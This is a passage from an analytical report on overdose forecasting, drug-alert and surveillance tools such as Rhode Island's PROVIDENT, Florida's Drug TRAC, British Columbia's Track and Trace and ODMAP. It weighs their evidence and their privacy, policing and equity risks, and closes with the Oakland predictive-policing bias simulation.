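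Digital-rights groups object to this kind of reuse. In TalkingDrugs' *Dealing With Surveillance in Harm Reduction AI Tools*, Chloé Berthélémy of the European Digital Rights network calls risk assessment algorithms "a dangerous slippery slope" and warns that others could repurpose the data to do more harm. She adds that people who depend on someone for support can't freely refuse monitoring through wearable devices.

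TalkingDrugs, a harm-reduction outlet, says that people could lose treatment, insurance or welfare benefits if software labels them as risky, but it gives no example of social media monitoring leading to this. As an alternative, it describes Drugbot, a chatbot that the British treatment organisation Cranstoun runs to warn people about contaminated drugs nearby, using their location data. Drugbot's developers stress that they tell users how they handle the data.

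Monitoring could also drive people away from the forums it depends on. Smith and colleagues report that Reddit users have already discussed moving their drug conversations to private chats on Telegram or WhatsApp. If many did, there would be fewer public posts, and researchers might mistake this for a fall in drug use. The harm to people who use drugs would be greater, because only members of a private chat would see a warning there that a certain pill had made others collapse. Nobody has measured how many people have left because of monitoring.

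Sellers appear to adapt as well. Facebook and Instagram blocked searches for opioid hashtags in April 2018, and a few months later Li and colleagues found sellers using misspellings such as "#oxycodine".

Supporters of monitoring reply that public posts could reveal a lethal batch before official systems do. Official systems have to wait until a laboratory receives a sample or an ambulance crew treats someone, whereas a person who has just had a bad reaction can warn others at once. The argument is plausible, but none of these studies shows that software found a lethal batch before a laboratory did.

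The best recent example is tianeptine, an antidepressant that US shops sell as "gas station heroin". Penn LDI's *Reddit Could Be an Early Warning System for Drug Harms* (2026) reports that Reddit posts mentioning tianeptine rose from 1,555 in 2022 to 2,358 in 2023, and that many described dependence and withdrawal. A health department monitoring Reddit at the time could have seen the increase, but the analysis came out in July 2026, too late to serve as an early warning.

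Health agencies can also measure drug use without reading anyone's posts. According to the Government of Canada's *Targeted initiatives to respond to the illegal drug crisis* (2026), Health Canada analyses wastewater from more than 60 sites for over 550 substances. Wastewater includes traces from people who never post online, and it doesn't identify anyone. It can't show how a drug made people feel, but a health department could learn that from public forums without storing usernames.

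## Rhode Island: forecasting overdoses by neighbourhood

Rhode Island's PROVIDENT project forecasts which neighbourhoods will have the most overdose deaths over the next six months, so that outreach workers can take naloxone and other help there first. Researchers at Brown University, New York University and the University of California, Berkeley built the model with the state health department. It scores small areas rather than individuals, so a wrong forecast can't cause a patient to lose a prescription. A wrong forecast can still send help to the wrong place or stigmatise a neighbourhood.

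### How the model picks 162 neighbourhoods

The researchers used 809 census block groups, each with roughly 600 to 3,000 residents. These were the smallest areas for which they could get both death records and census data. For each area, they collected data on past overdose deaths and ambulance runs for non-fatal opioid overdoses, along with PDMP counts of opioid and buprenorphine prescriptions. They added census estimates of conditions such as poverty, and information about land use, health care and social services.

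Two models then predict each area's deaths in the coming half-year. One is a gradient boosting machine, the same type of model as in the Florida study of medical records, and it uses data from the previous two half-years. The other, called a super learner, uses only the latest half-year. It blends several algorithms and gives more weight to those that predict best on data held back from training. The final score is a weighted average:

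score = 0.92 × gradient boosting prediction + 0.08 × super learner prediction

The program flags the 20% of areas with the highest scores, 162 in all, but must include at least one in each of the state's 39 cities and towns. The health department chose 20% because outreach groups could not realistically prioritise more. The department and the researchers agreed before the trial that, to meet their target, the flagged areas had to contain at least 40% of the state's overdose deaths in the following six months.

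The table shows how the model did against this target. The last row shows a simple alternative, which picks the areas with the most past deaths, again with at least one per town. This approximates the department's usual practice.

| Share of overdose deaths in the chosen areas | July–Dec 2019 | Jan–June 2020 | July–Dec 2020 | Jan–June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROVIDENT | 37.0% | 43.3% | 42.4% | 45.7% |
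| Gradient boosting alone | 35.6% | 43.3% | 42.4% | 46.2% |
| Areas with the most past deaths | 34.9% | 32.1% | 36.4% | 36.0% |

PROVIDENT averaged 40.2% in the two testing periods and 44.1% in the two validation periods that followed. The super learner contributed almost nothing. The model kept working during the pandemic, when drug use and services changed, but all four periods used deaths in Rhode Island, so the results are not external validation.

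The last row shows how much the machine learning adds. At the 2020 rate, about 185 people in the state died of overdoses every six months. PROVIDENT's areas would have contained about 82 of those deaths, and the areas on the simple list about 67. If outreach prevented one in five deaths in the areas it covered, using PROVIDENT instead of the simple list would save about three more lives every six months. That is a worthwhile gain, but much smaller than a reader might expect from the headline figure of 44%.

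Most individual flags also looked wrong after six months. There were 82 deaths across 162 areas, so about half of the flagged areas, and probably more, had none. More than half of all deaths happened in unflagged areas. On average, though, a flagged area had about three times as many deaths as an unflagged one.

Other states may be able to forecast as well with less data. *Evaluating the predictive performance of different data sources to forecast overdose deaths* (Halifax, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found that census data combined with any one of ambulance runs, prescription records, or releases from jail and prison met the project's target on average. A health department could therefore probably leave out jail records, which partly reflect whom the police arrest.

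The result also suggests that much of the model's accuracy comes from neighbourhood characteristics that hardly change. Census estimates of poverty vary little from year to year, and the PROVIDENT researchers acknowledge that relying on them may favour areas with persistently high death rates over new hotspots. Such a model is more useful for deciding where to base a long-term service than for detecting a sudden outbreak.

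### How outreach groups received the forecasts

The researchers gave the forecasts to three non-profit organisations that provide most of the state's harm reduction services, such as naloxone, clean needles and fentanyl test strips. Staff logged in to an online map that showed the flagged areas. They could click on an area to see its earlier flags, census figures and busiest public places, which the researchers had identified from anonymous mobile phone data.

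*Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers* (Gray, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) reports that each organisation could earn up to $10,000 a year for attending training. The training began with ten hours on topics such as rates and how to read a map. The researchers also supplied iPads. In return, they asked each organisation to log in at least once every six months and to assess one neighbourhood of its choice.

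Everyone with access to the map signed an agreement not to share the information with law enforcement. The map would be useful to the police because it combines predicted overdoses with the places where people gather. Without the agreement, police could use a forecast meant for distributing naloxone to decide where to patrol, as they could with forecasts based on drug arrests in Oakland.

### The randomised trial

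The trial randomly assigned each of 39 cities and towns to an intervention or control group. According to Syfrah (2021), which reproduces the trial's entry in a public registry, it ran from November 2021 to August 2024. In the intervention towns, organisations could see which areas the model had flagged. The control towns kept their usual services and data, including the health department's monthly maps of recent overdoses, but their forecasts were hidden. The main outcome was overdoses per 10,000 residents, counting both accidental overdose deaths and ambulance runs for non-fatal opioid overdoses.

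The registry posted results on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later the trial's leader, Brandon Marshall of Brown University, presented the findings in an NDARC webinar, *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026). Neither Syfrah's copy of the registry entry nor the webinar's announcement includes the overdose figures, and no journal article on whether the forecasts reduced overdoses appears to have come out by late 2026.

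Even a clear difference between the two groups of towns could be misleading, because the same three organisations worked in both. If the forecasts led them to move staff from a control town to an intervention town, overdoses might rise in the first and fall in the second. The trial would then show a benefit even if overdoses had not fallen across the state.

The reliance on ambulance runs creates another difficulty. Prevent Overdose RI, the state's overdose information site, lists a study in *Overdose Research in RI* that found that many overdoses received no medical attention and that peers often used naloxone. If outreach workers hand out more naloxone, more people may revive a friend without calling an ambulance. Recorded overdoses would then fall even if just as many people overdosed. Deaths are a more reliable measure, but there are far fewer of them, so chance affects the result more.

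### Did the forecasts change where people looked?

Because the program also scored the control towns and hid the results, researchers could test whether seeing a flag affected which areas users clicked on. In *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, Skinner, Neill and colleagues recorded the clicks of 36 users. The table compares areas with a visible flag to areas whose flag was hidden. The adjusted ratio accounts for factors such as poverty, race and recent overdoses, and a ratio above 1 means that users were more likely to click on an area with a visible flag.

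| Forecast period | Visible flag: areas viewed | Hidden flag: areas viewed | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021–June 2022 | 91.6% | 52.2% | 1.67 (1.31–2.14) |
| June–Nov 2022 | 28.7% | 10.3% | 2.20 (1.00–4.86) |
| Nov 2022–July 2023 | 61.1% | 43.3% | 1.29 (0.93–1.78) |
| July–Dec 2023 | 54.2% | 22.7% | 2.41 (1.50–3.86) |
| Dec 2023–July 2024 | 31.5% | 32.9% | 0.97 (0.67–1.42) |

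Skinner and colleagues report an association in every period, but their figures show a clear one only in the first and fourth. The association is borderline in the second period, uncertain in the third and absent in the last. They reasonably suggest that training and curiosity boosted early use. In the last period, some users were still returning to areas the model had previously flagged.

Users also paid less attention to unflagged areas. In late 2023, they viewed about 10% of these areas in intervention towns, compared with 23% in control towns. A tool that directs attention is supposed to do this, but more than half of the state's overdose deaths occur in unflagged areas, so the shift could do harm if outreach workers came to regard those areas as safe.

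Users viewed 630 of the 809 areas online at least once but completed assessment or planning surveys for only 84. Viewing an area doesn't mean anyone visited it, and the study didn't count naloxone kits or hours of outreach, so it can't show whether more help reached the flagged areas.

Gray and colleagues held focus groups with 15 staff members in spring 2022, about six months after the launch. Some hardly used maps of any kind. One worker said of the health department's maps of recent overdoses that "we still go to the same places". Another, who had spent years in the field, thought a map would probably help other people more. Staff most trusted what their clients told them. Many were short of time, equipment and colleagues. Staff also spoke of the trauma of losing clients.

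Other workers found the forecasts useful, especially in places they didn't know. One looked up the busiest spots before visiting an unfamiliar area. Members of the same group recalled hearing that overdoses had passed an alert threshold in a community where this was unusual, and realising that PROVIDENT had already flagged the area. This is encouraging, but the program flags a fifth of the state at a time, so some matches will happen by chance.

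### Labelling a place

A false positive from PROVIDENT wastes some of an outreach team's time and marks a neighbourhood as high risk. The project's published studies do not measure whether this label hurt residents. Most people could not see the label because it was behind a login.

The label gives little information about any one resident. If the flagged areas had average populations, about one person in 2,700 there died of an overdose in each half-year. An outreach team can use the map to decide where to park its van, but a landlord or insurer who used it to judge applicants would be treating thousands of people alike because of a few deaths.

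A 2022 study by Cartus and colleagues, listed by Prevent Overdose RI, found higher rates of fatal overdose in poorer, less White and more Hispanic neighbourhoods. It also found that patterns of risk across neighbourhoods differed from those across individuals.

The PROVIDENT researchers checked which kinds of neighbourhood the model selected. The figures below are averages for the two validation periods. High-poverty areas are those where more than 20% of residents live below the federal poverty line.

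| Type of neighbourhood | Flagged by PROVIDENT | Chosen by past deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Urban, majority non-White | 52.5% | 42.7% |
| Urban, racially mixed | 29.0% | 20.1% |
| Urban, majority White | 5.0% | 13.4% |
| Non-urban, high poverty | 32.0% | 30.6% |
| Non-urban, other | 13.1% | 15.7% |

The model flagged more than half of the urban neighbourhoods with a non-White majority, but only one in twenty of those with a White majority. The gap was much smaller with the simple list of past deaths. As long as a flag brings only naloxone and outreach, the difference favours non-White neighbourhoods. It may be justified, since Black residents had the highest overdose death rate in the state between 2016 and 2022.

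These figures count areas, not deaths, so they can't show whether the model misses a larger share of deaths in White neighbourhoods than in others. The share of deaths missed would be the closest equivalent to the false negative rates researchers have compared for clinic models. A person who uses drugs in a mostly White part of a city is very likely to live in an unflagged area, whatever their own risk.

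Choosing the right neighbourhood also doesn't guarantee that help reaches the right people in it. In another study on the state's list, Brown and colleagues (2023) found that Black, Hispanic and other non-White clients of a harm reduction service were less likely than White clients to receive naloxone. If that pattern continued, more visits to non-White neighbourhoods could still leave their non-White residents with less protection.

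Few people live in rural areas, so even a high death rate there produces few deaths. The rule of one flag per town keeps the program from leaving out small towns, but it also means that some flagged areas have fewer expected deaths than others that are not flagged. In a town with few deaths, "high risk" may mean only that an area ranks first locally, but the map highlights it in the same way as a neighbourhood with several deaths.

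The rule did not determine how poor areas outside the cities would be treated. In the tests before launch, PROVIDENT flagged 27.8% of them, compared with 43.1% for the simple list. In validation, it flagged slightly more of them than the list did. Judging from the published percentages, there are only about 36 of these areas, so the earlier gap was five or six areas. That gap is a reason to keep checking, but it is weak evidence of a lasting bias.

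Because the program must flag 20% of neighbourhoods, a neighbourhood can also keep its label after conditions there improve. If deaths halved everywhere, the program would still flag 162 neighbourhoods.

### The case for forecasting

Cerdá and colleagues argue for forecasts because services are scarce. Health departments can't send outreach teams everywhere, so they already choose between places, often using outdated figures or their staff's personal knowledge. State and local governments will receive more than $50 billion over 18 years from lawsuits against drug companies, and must spend 85% of it on treatment and prevention. Cerdá and two of her co-authors, Neill and Marshall, helped run PROVIDENT, so they have an interest in its success, but health departments do have to choose where to send their teams.

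Recent evidence supports their doubts about relying on the latest ambulance data. Skinner, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Association of non-fatal overdose surveillance data with concurrent and future overdose deaths*, found that spikes in non-fatal overdoses in Rhode Island coincided with more deaths in the same month, but the link was weaker when the ambulance data were older. So a map of last month's overdoses is a poorer guide to the coming month than it may seem. The health department's monthly maps also label places, so giving up the forecasts would not remove the harm of labelling.

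Cerdá and colleagues want developers to settle four questions with local health workers before judging a model: how many areas the workers can serve; how much harm they hope to prevent; how to distribute flags across places, races and income groups; and how to spread resources within the state or county. This is good advice, because developers can't answer any of these questions with a standard measure such as the C statistic. The rule of one flag per town came out of such discussions.

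Rhode Island's prevention goal was far too ambitious. Cerdá and colleagues say the aim was to prevent 40% of overdose deaths within five years by working in 20% of areas. Those areas contain about 44% of deaths, so outreach would have to prevent about nine in ten of the deaths there. The model met its own target of locating 40% of deaths, but locating deaths is much easier than preventing them.

The HEALing Communities Study, a larger project that Cerdá and colleagues use as an example of how models can advise counties, aimed to cut opioid overdoses by 40%. It expanded naloxone distribution, addiction treatment and safer prescribing in 34 communities in four states, with 33 others as controls. According to *Organizational perspectives on the impacts of scaling up overdose education*, it did not significantly reduce opioid overdose deaths. The trial did not test neighbourhood forecasts, but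 it also suggests caution, because better planning and more services did not clearly reduce deaths.

### Ethical guidance for health departments

Bennett Allen, who helped build PROVIDENT, later co-wrote *Ethical challenges and opportunities for integrating predictive analytics in community-based overdose prevention* (Allen, Urmanche and colleagues, 2026), which lists five ethical considerations for developers of such tools. The table pairs each with an example from the Rhode Island evidence.

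| Consideration | How it could arise in Rhode Island |
|---|---|
| Institutional responsibility | Universities built the model, the health department helped set its targets and non-profits acted on it, so it may be unclear who answers for a neglected neighbourhood |
| Oversimplification of complex social realities | A single label covers areas with several deaths and areas that merely rank first in a quiet town |
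| Data and algorithmic bias | Ambulance records leave out people whose friends revive them at home |
| Community displacement in decision making | A map could overrule outreach workers who know the area and its people |
| Equity trade-offs | A guaranteed flag for every town takes some flags away from places with more expected deaths |

Experienced workers in the focus groups felt free to ignore the maps, which makes displacement somewhat less of a concern. They would have less freedom if a funder made grants depend on visits to flagged areas. Their independence also limits what a forecast can achieve, because it can prevent deaths only if someone acts on it.

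Allen and colleagues make five recommendations to developers, public health authorities and frontline organisations for using these tools responsibly and fairly. They argue that communities need to take part in decisions about the tools, which could otherwise undermine the trust that outreach depends on.

Allen is also leading a project to turn this research into a toolkit for state and local health departments. CDUHR lists the project, *Supporting Ethical Overdose Prediction for State and Local Public Health Authorities*, as running from December 2025 to December 2026, with ethicists and public health leaders helping to shape the guidance. One of the most practical questions for the toolkit is who may see a forecast. Gray and colleagues plan a public version of the PROVIDENT map that needs no login, and the agreement that keeps the current forecasts from the police could not keep them from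 viewing a public map.

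## Florida and British Columbia: drug alerts shared with police

Outreach groups in Rhode Island had to agree not to share their forecasts with law enforcement. In Florida and British Columbia, by contrast, police and health workers receive the same warnings about dangerous drugs. Neither system scores individuals' risk, but even an accurate warning can do harm if police respond badly.

### Drug TRAC in Florida

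The non-profit Project Overdose unveiled Drug TRAC in October 2025. The system uses anonymised blood and urine test results from private laboratories to track changes in the drugs people are taking. It receives tens of thousands of results a month, mostly from urine tests, according to the Miami Herald's *A Florida nonprofit wants AI to warn communities in real time*. A dashboard, updated nightly, shows trends for 80 to 90 substances, down to the ZIP code. A linked service, DrugAlert.ai, can send alerts to police, health officials and hospitals.

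Project Overdose sent the first alert before a large music festival in Orlando. County News' *Drug tracking software helps counties identify trends, save lives* reports that the group emailed local police, schools and community leaders about carfentanil, an opioid about 100 times as potent as fentanyl. Andrae Bailey, who founded Project Overdose, said the alert potentially saved lives, but he gave no figures. Festival-goers were not among the reported recipients, so the alert could help them only if someone passed it on.

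It is also unclear how much the urine tests contributed. County News describes carfentanil in counterfeit pills and powders, but a urine test can't show what form a drug came in. Other systems had already detected the problem. *Another carfentanil fatal outbreak in Florida* (2025), published almost two months before the launch, reported that monthly carfentanil deaths had reached new levels.

Sources disagree about what Drug TRAC does. ClickOrlando's *Florida unveils AI system to predict deadly drug threats before they hit* (2025) lists ambulance calls, arrest records and "street-level intelligence" among its data. Social Innovation Technologies (2025), the firm that builds the software, called it fully operational across Florida in November 2025. Two months later, the University of Central Florida (UCF, 2026), whose researcher Kendall Cortelyou helped design the system, said arrest records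 would feed into a predictive algorithm that was still about six months away. Drug TRAC was therefore probably a fast monitoring system in early 2026 that could not yet make forecasts. Adding arrest records would make its forecasts depend partly on where police make arrests.

The only evidence that the system is fast and useful is its developers' own claims. Bailey told County News that Drug TRAC can identify in two weeks a new drug that the CDC might take two years to report. The public accounts give no count of false alarms or missed drugs. *Toxicology Test Results for Public Health Surveillance of the Opioid Epidemic* compared trends in toxicology results with signals from emergency departments, and Project Overdose could test for such errors in the same way.

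A test of the system would need to account for who gives samples. More positive results in one ZIP code could mean that a new drug has arrived, or that a treatment clinic there has started testing more patients. A panel of 90 known substances may also miss a drug that isn't on it, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to catch new drugs. A fall in deaths would be weak evidence that the system works, because Bailey and the Seminole County sheriff announced a 46% drop for 2024 before the launch.

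Bailey, who heads the non-profit that promotes the system, also co-founded Social Innovation Technologies and so has a stake in the firm's success. The firm's press release does not list a funder.

### Track and Trace in British Columbia

Unregulated drugs killed about 1,830 people in British Columbia in 2025, according to Asian Pacific Post's *B.C. taps AI to fight toxic drug crisis*. In April 2026 the provincial government announced Track and Trace, a two-year pilot it funds with $300,000 a year. Aidos Innovations, a non-profit that grew out of the University of British Columbia, runs the pilot.

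In the method UBC (2026) describes, police send in seized drugs that they do not need for criminal cases. Chemists use mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to find each sample's ingredients and impurities. This mixture is a "fingerprint" of how someone made the drug. AI software then looks for similar fingerprints from other places and dates, and predicts where related batches may appear. The UBC team is also developing molecular "licence plates" that legitimate manufacturers could add to their products to help investigators trace diverted supplies.

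The B.C. government lists 15 police forces and the Canada Border Services Agency as supporters. In an announcement reproduced in Voice Online's *Illicit drug trade* (2026), the government promises law enforcement a dashboard for mapping drugs and tracing supply chains. It also promises health services earlier warnings of toxic additives.

The pilot had only begun to receive samples when the province announced it, and the launch material gives no accuracy figures. Victoria's police chief, Fiona Wilson, compared the technology to the arrival of DNA testing. To meet that standard, the software would have to be extremely accurate, because even a very low error rate can produce many false links. Suppose the laboratory analyses 1,000 samples, two from each of 500 batches. That makes 499,500 possible pairs, of which 500 are true matches. Software that found every true match but wrongly linked one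 in 1,000 unrelated pairs would also produce 499 false links, so about half of its links would be wrong. Even a true match would show only that two samples had a common source, and a batch can pass through many hands before police seize any of it.

The samples also depend on what police do. Simon Fraser University's *Reports of drug seizures by police rose during first year of decriminalization* (2026) reports that police seized drugs from people in Vancouver more often while they were not meant to arrest anyone for carrying small amounts for personal use. More seizures in a neighbourhood would put more samples on the map even if its drug supply had not changed. Leaving out drugs from prosecuted cases protects defendants, but it may remove many of the large seizures that would reveal most about suppliers.

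### ODMAP: one map for outreach and undercover police

Health workers can respond to news of a dangerous drug batch by handing out naloxone, and police can use the same information to plan a raid. The Overdose Detection Mapping Application Program (ODMAP), a US service, supports both responses. A regional anti-trafficking programme for Washington and Baltimore runs it and offers it free to public agencies. ODMAP (2023) reported more than 29,000 users, including police, ambulance crews and health departments.

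For each suspected overdose, users must enter the time, the location, whether the person died and whether anyone gave naloxone. They can also add a case number and the person's age and sex, according to CSTE, the US council of state epidemiologists. The program plots the overdoses on a map and sends an alert when the number spikes within a rolling 24-hour period.

*Tribally-led mobile outreach* describes a health service on a Rocky Mountain reservation that finds the map helpful for targeting visits by its outreach van. The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, tells police departments that they can use the map to find hotspots and "assign undercover cops or other responses". Its example is Berkeley County, West Virginia, where nearly 20% of overdoses occurred at a single location and police concentrated their efforts there.

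This advice seems to conflict with the rules that health officials describe. *ODMAP FAQs*, from the state health officials' association ASTHO, cites the attorney general's position that agencies should not use ODMAP for prosecution or enforcement, and suggests that local governments add their own safeguards. Users interviewed for the pilot study *ODMAP* saw value in sharing data but described conflicting privacy standards and a need for clearer guidance.

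Police involvement can also make people afraid to call for help. A 2018 Indiana law lets prosecutors treat a fatal overdose as equivalent to homicide. *If everyone knew about this, how many lives could we save?* cites evidence that such prosecutions deter people from calling 911. Indiana's Good Samaritan law protects a caller who gives naloxone, but not the person who overdosed.

These studies did not measure whether ODMAP itself discourages calls for help. If it did, the map would become more dangerous and also less accurate, because unreported overdoses would not appear on it. A neighbourhood with aggressive policing could then seem safer than it was, and health workers might send less naloxone there.

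### Overdoses near drug seizures

A warning that leads police to seize drugs could also cause overdoses more directly. Someone who loses a regular supplier may go into withdrawal, lose tolerance within days and then buy a product of unknown strength. In *Spatiotemporal Analysis Exploring the Effect of Law Enforcement Drug Market Disruptions* (2023), Ray, Korzeniewski and colleagues looked for signs of this in Indianapolis. They used the times and locations of 2,110 opioid seizures, 3,039 stimulant seizures and 1,171 overdose deaths in 2020 and 2021, along with ambulance records of non-fatal overdoses.

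The researchers counted every pair of a drug seizure and an overdose that occurred within 100, 250 or 500 metres and 7, 14 or 21 days of each other. They shuffled the seizure dates 200 times, leaving the locations unchanged, to see how many pairs chance would produce. Overdoses clustered around opioid seizures at every distance and time window. For stimulant seizures, the clustering was clear only within 100 metres and 7 days.

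The size of the increase is uncertain. Ray and colleagues report twice as many deaths as expected within 500 metres and 7 days of an opioid seizure. Within 21 days at the same distance, they counted 23.6 deaths per 100 seizures, only about 16% above the middle of the range expected by chance (18.0 to 22.7).

These two results are hard to reconcile. If the deaths expected by chance are spread evenly over time, about seven per 100 seizures would fall in the 7-day window, and doubling them would add seven more. The 21-day window includes those seven days, but its total is only about three above the middle of the range. Either deaths fell below normal in the other 14 days or one of the figures is wrong.

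The published formula counts overdoses both before and after a seizure. The researchers therefore also compared the two periods and found that deaths rose after opioid seizures by more than chance would explain.

Two later studies used a model in which the seizure must come before the overdose. *Overdose as a complex contagion* (Humphrey, Schwab and colleagues) reanalysed the Indianapolis data, adjusting for neighbourhood poverty, vacant housing and season. *Law Enforcement Drug Seizures and Opioid-Involved Overdose Mortality* (Kral, Humphrey and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,833 opioid deaths in San Francisco. In this model, one overdose raises the chance of others nearby soon afterwards. The ratios below show how much a seizure within 250 metres multiplied the rate of these follow-on overdoses, not the neighbourhood's total rate.

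| Time window | Indianapolis, non-fatal overdoses (95% confidence interval) | San Francisco, opioid deaths (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | not tested | 1.39 (1.15–1.68) |
| 3 days | 2.62 (1.87–3.67) | 1.30 (1.20–1.39) |
| 7 days | 2.17 (1.87–2.59) | 1.18 (1.14–1.22) |
| 14 days | 1.83 (1.66–2.02) | not tested |

The ratios shrink as the window lengthens, which fits the explanation that people overdose soon after losing their supply. This pattern doesn't prove that seizures cause overdoses, because a dangerous batch could lead to overdoses and attract police in the same week. Shuffling the dates would not remove that link. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that police may have targeted areas at greater risk. People may also overdose far from where they buy drugs. The two Indianapolis studies share most of their data, and all five people who wrote the San Francisco paper also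 worked on the second Indianapolis study, so independent teams still need to repeat the work.

Even so, the evidence is strong enough to affect how agencies plan. Ray and colleagues suggest that police notify overdose prevention services promptly after a seizure. An outreach team could then take naloxone to the area on the days when the risk may be highest. This would help whether the seizure caused the danger or it was already rising there.

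### Sudden alerts and slow causes

Rhodes and Lancaster argue that the idea of an "outbreak" itself encourages a police response. When an alert presents a drug as a new and urgent threat, officials tend to use the powers they already have, often to try to eliminate supply. The researchers call this an "enforcement reflex". In their account, tighter policing of prescription opioids helped create new heroin markets, so each emergency response contributed to the next emergency.

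They call overdose a "slow emergency" and blame it on deindustrialisation, drug marketing and the criminalisation of people who use drugs. Short-term alerts reveal little about such causes. In British Columbia, for example, First Nations people died from toxic drugs at 5.4 times the rate of other residents in the first half of 2025, and a chemical fingerprint can't explain that gap.

Rhodes and Lancaster's point about enforcement is more convincing than the worry that alerts distract from the long-term causes of addiction. The Track and Trace pilot costs $300,000 a year, while the province spends $100 million a year on gang enforcement and community prevention, so cancelling the pilot would free little money for housing or treatment. Doctors also need to know what is in this week's drugs.

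Agencies reply that seizures and toxicology are often the first sign of a new drug. Chicago's experience in May 2024, described in *Overdoses Involving Medetomidine Mixed with Opioids*, partly supports them. Ambulance calls rose over the weekend of 11 May, and the city issued an alert on 14 May. Tests on drug samples then found medetomidine, a sedative, and a second alert followed on 20 May. The rise in ambulance calls was the first sign, but doctors needed the laboratory results to know which drug to look for.

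*Association of Law Enforcement Seizures of Heroin, Fentanyl, and Carfentanil* found a significant link between Ohio's crime-laboratory records of seized drugs and overdose deaths from 2014 to 2017, and recommends using the records as an indicator of deaths. Ray and colleagues cite the study as consistent with their finding that overdoses rise around seizures. Both readings could be correct, since seizures may reveal a deadly supply and also push people towards a less familiar one.

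### Keeping health and police data apart

The simplest safeguard is to share only aggregated data. Drug TRAC removes names and reports results by area, and Bailey told County News that nobody could legally use the data against anyone. That may be true in court, but police can still use the data to send more patrols to a ZIP code. If few people in an area take tests, the total could also suggest which clinic the results came from.

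The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *ODMAP Data Privacy Guidance* (2020) explains that only approved users at participating agencies can open the national map. These agencies include police forces, so the limit mostly keeps out the public. In Wyoming, state investigators refused a request for redacted records, according to Route Fifty's *The Potentially Life-Saving Map That Most Can’t See* (2023). Residents could not easily check how officials used the map.

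A ban on using the data in prosecutions offers only partial protection. Lethbridge News Now's *B.C. ‘chemical fingerprint’ scheme to track illicit drugs* (2026) reports that Wilson said investigators would not use Track and Trace results to seek charges "at this time", but that she hopes prosecutors will eventually use them. Glenn Sammis, one of the project's chemists, says its focus is "not arresting people". Even under a permanent ban, if officers use a map to choose a street, search someone there and find drugs, prosecutors can rely on the drugs without mentioning the map.

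Closing that gap would require rules on patrols and searches as well as on evidence in court. Health departments could also tell police which drug is circulating and how to respond to an overdose, but give locations only to outreach and medical teams. Officers would still know to carry extra naloxone, but they would not have the locations to use in planning raids.

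## Oakland: what happens when police software learns from drug arrests

Police can use their own records of past drug crime, rather than a health department's map, to decide where to look for drugs. *To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), simulated what could happen in Oakland, California, if software called PredPol used such records to choose where officers patrol. Oakland's police did not use PredPol, and the company that sold it said it did not predict drug crime.

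### What went into the simulation

PredPol's developers had published their formula and tested it with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, as Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe. The formula comes from earthquake research. An earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby, and the developers assumed that a crime similarly raises the chance of more crimes in the same place. Lum and Isaac divided Oakland into squares 150 metres wide and calculated a crime rate for each square on each day:

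predicted rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ωt)

Here μ is the square's long-run background rate, and the sum adds a term for each past crime recorded there. In each term, t is the number of days since the crime, θ is the number of further crimes it tends to trigger, and ω sets how fast its effect fades. In a hypothetical square with a background rate of 0.10 crimes a day, a new crime raises the prediction to 0.15. If half of that increase fades in a week, the prediction falls to 0.125 by the end of that week.

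The formula does not use race or income, but it can learn only from crimes the police know about. Lum and Isaac gave it Oakland's drug-crime records for 2010 and had it predict drug crime for each day of 2011, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* explains that the records included reports that did not lead to an arrest, and that about 65% of the incidents involved possession.

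For comparison, the researchers estimated how many people used drugs in each square. They combined the 2011 NSDUH results with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches census data. The estimate therefore has the same gaps as the survey.

### Where the simulated patrols went

*Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) reports that estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. Recorded drug crime was concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for three areas from the same data.

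| | Recorded drug incidents | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Area with the most records | 609 | 3.69 |
| Area with the second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Randomly chosen area | 7 | 2.36 |

Police had recorded 87 times as many incidents in the first area as in the random one, although estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high.

The simulated patrols followed the police records, so Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Yet estimated drug use was about the same across racial groups. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports that the software would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately, but gives no figure. Lum and Isaac compared Black residents with white residents, not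 patrols before and after the software's introduction, so the article misreads them in saying that the software could double police presence in Black neighbourhoods.

More patrols can mean more searches of people who have done nothing wrong. Kamani Holmes, who was born in Oakland, told Oakland North that officers searched him for drugs when he was 11 and playing outside with his brothers. They found nothing. The search happened years before PredPol existed, so it is evidence about heavy policing, not the software.

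### Objections to the simulation

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected that the company used reports of crimes such as robbery and car theft. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, he said it avoided drug crimes because these could be "selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". His objection limits what the study can show about PredPol's real customers, but he also concedes its main point about drug records. The Markup (2021), which analysed PredPol's real predictions, also notes that the Oakland study used none of them.

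The company had earlier described its product differently. Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed "drug crime" among the offences it could predict for San Francisco's police. The US National Institute of Justice also included drug crime in a $1.2 million forecasting competition in 2016.

A more serious weakness is that the comparison counts drug users where they live. People may carry, buy or sell drugs elsewhere, and about a third of the recorded incidents did not concern possession. HRDAG replies that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or social settings. That supports the estimate of where people use drugs but is little evidence of where they sell them. The researchers also estimated local drug use from demographic data, so they could have missed a street market that drew buyers from across the city.

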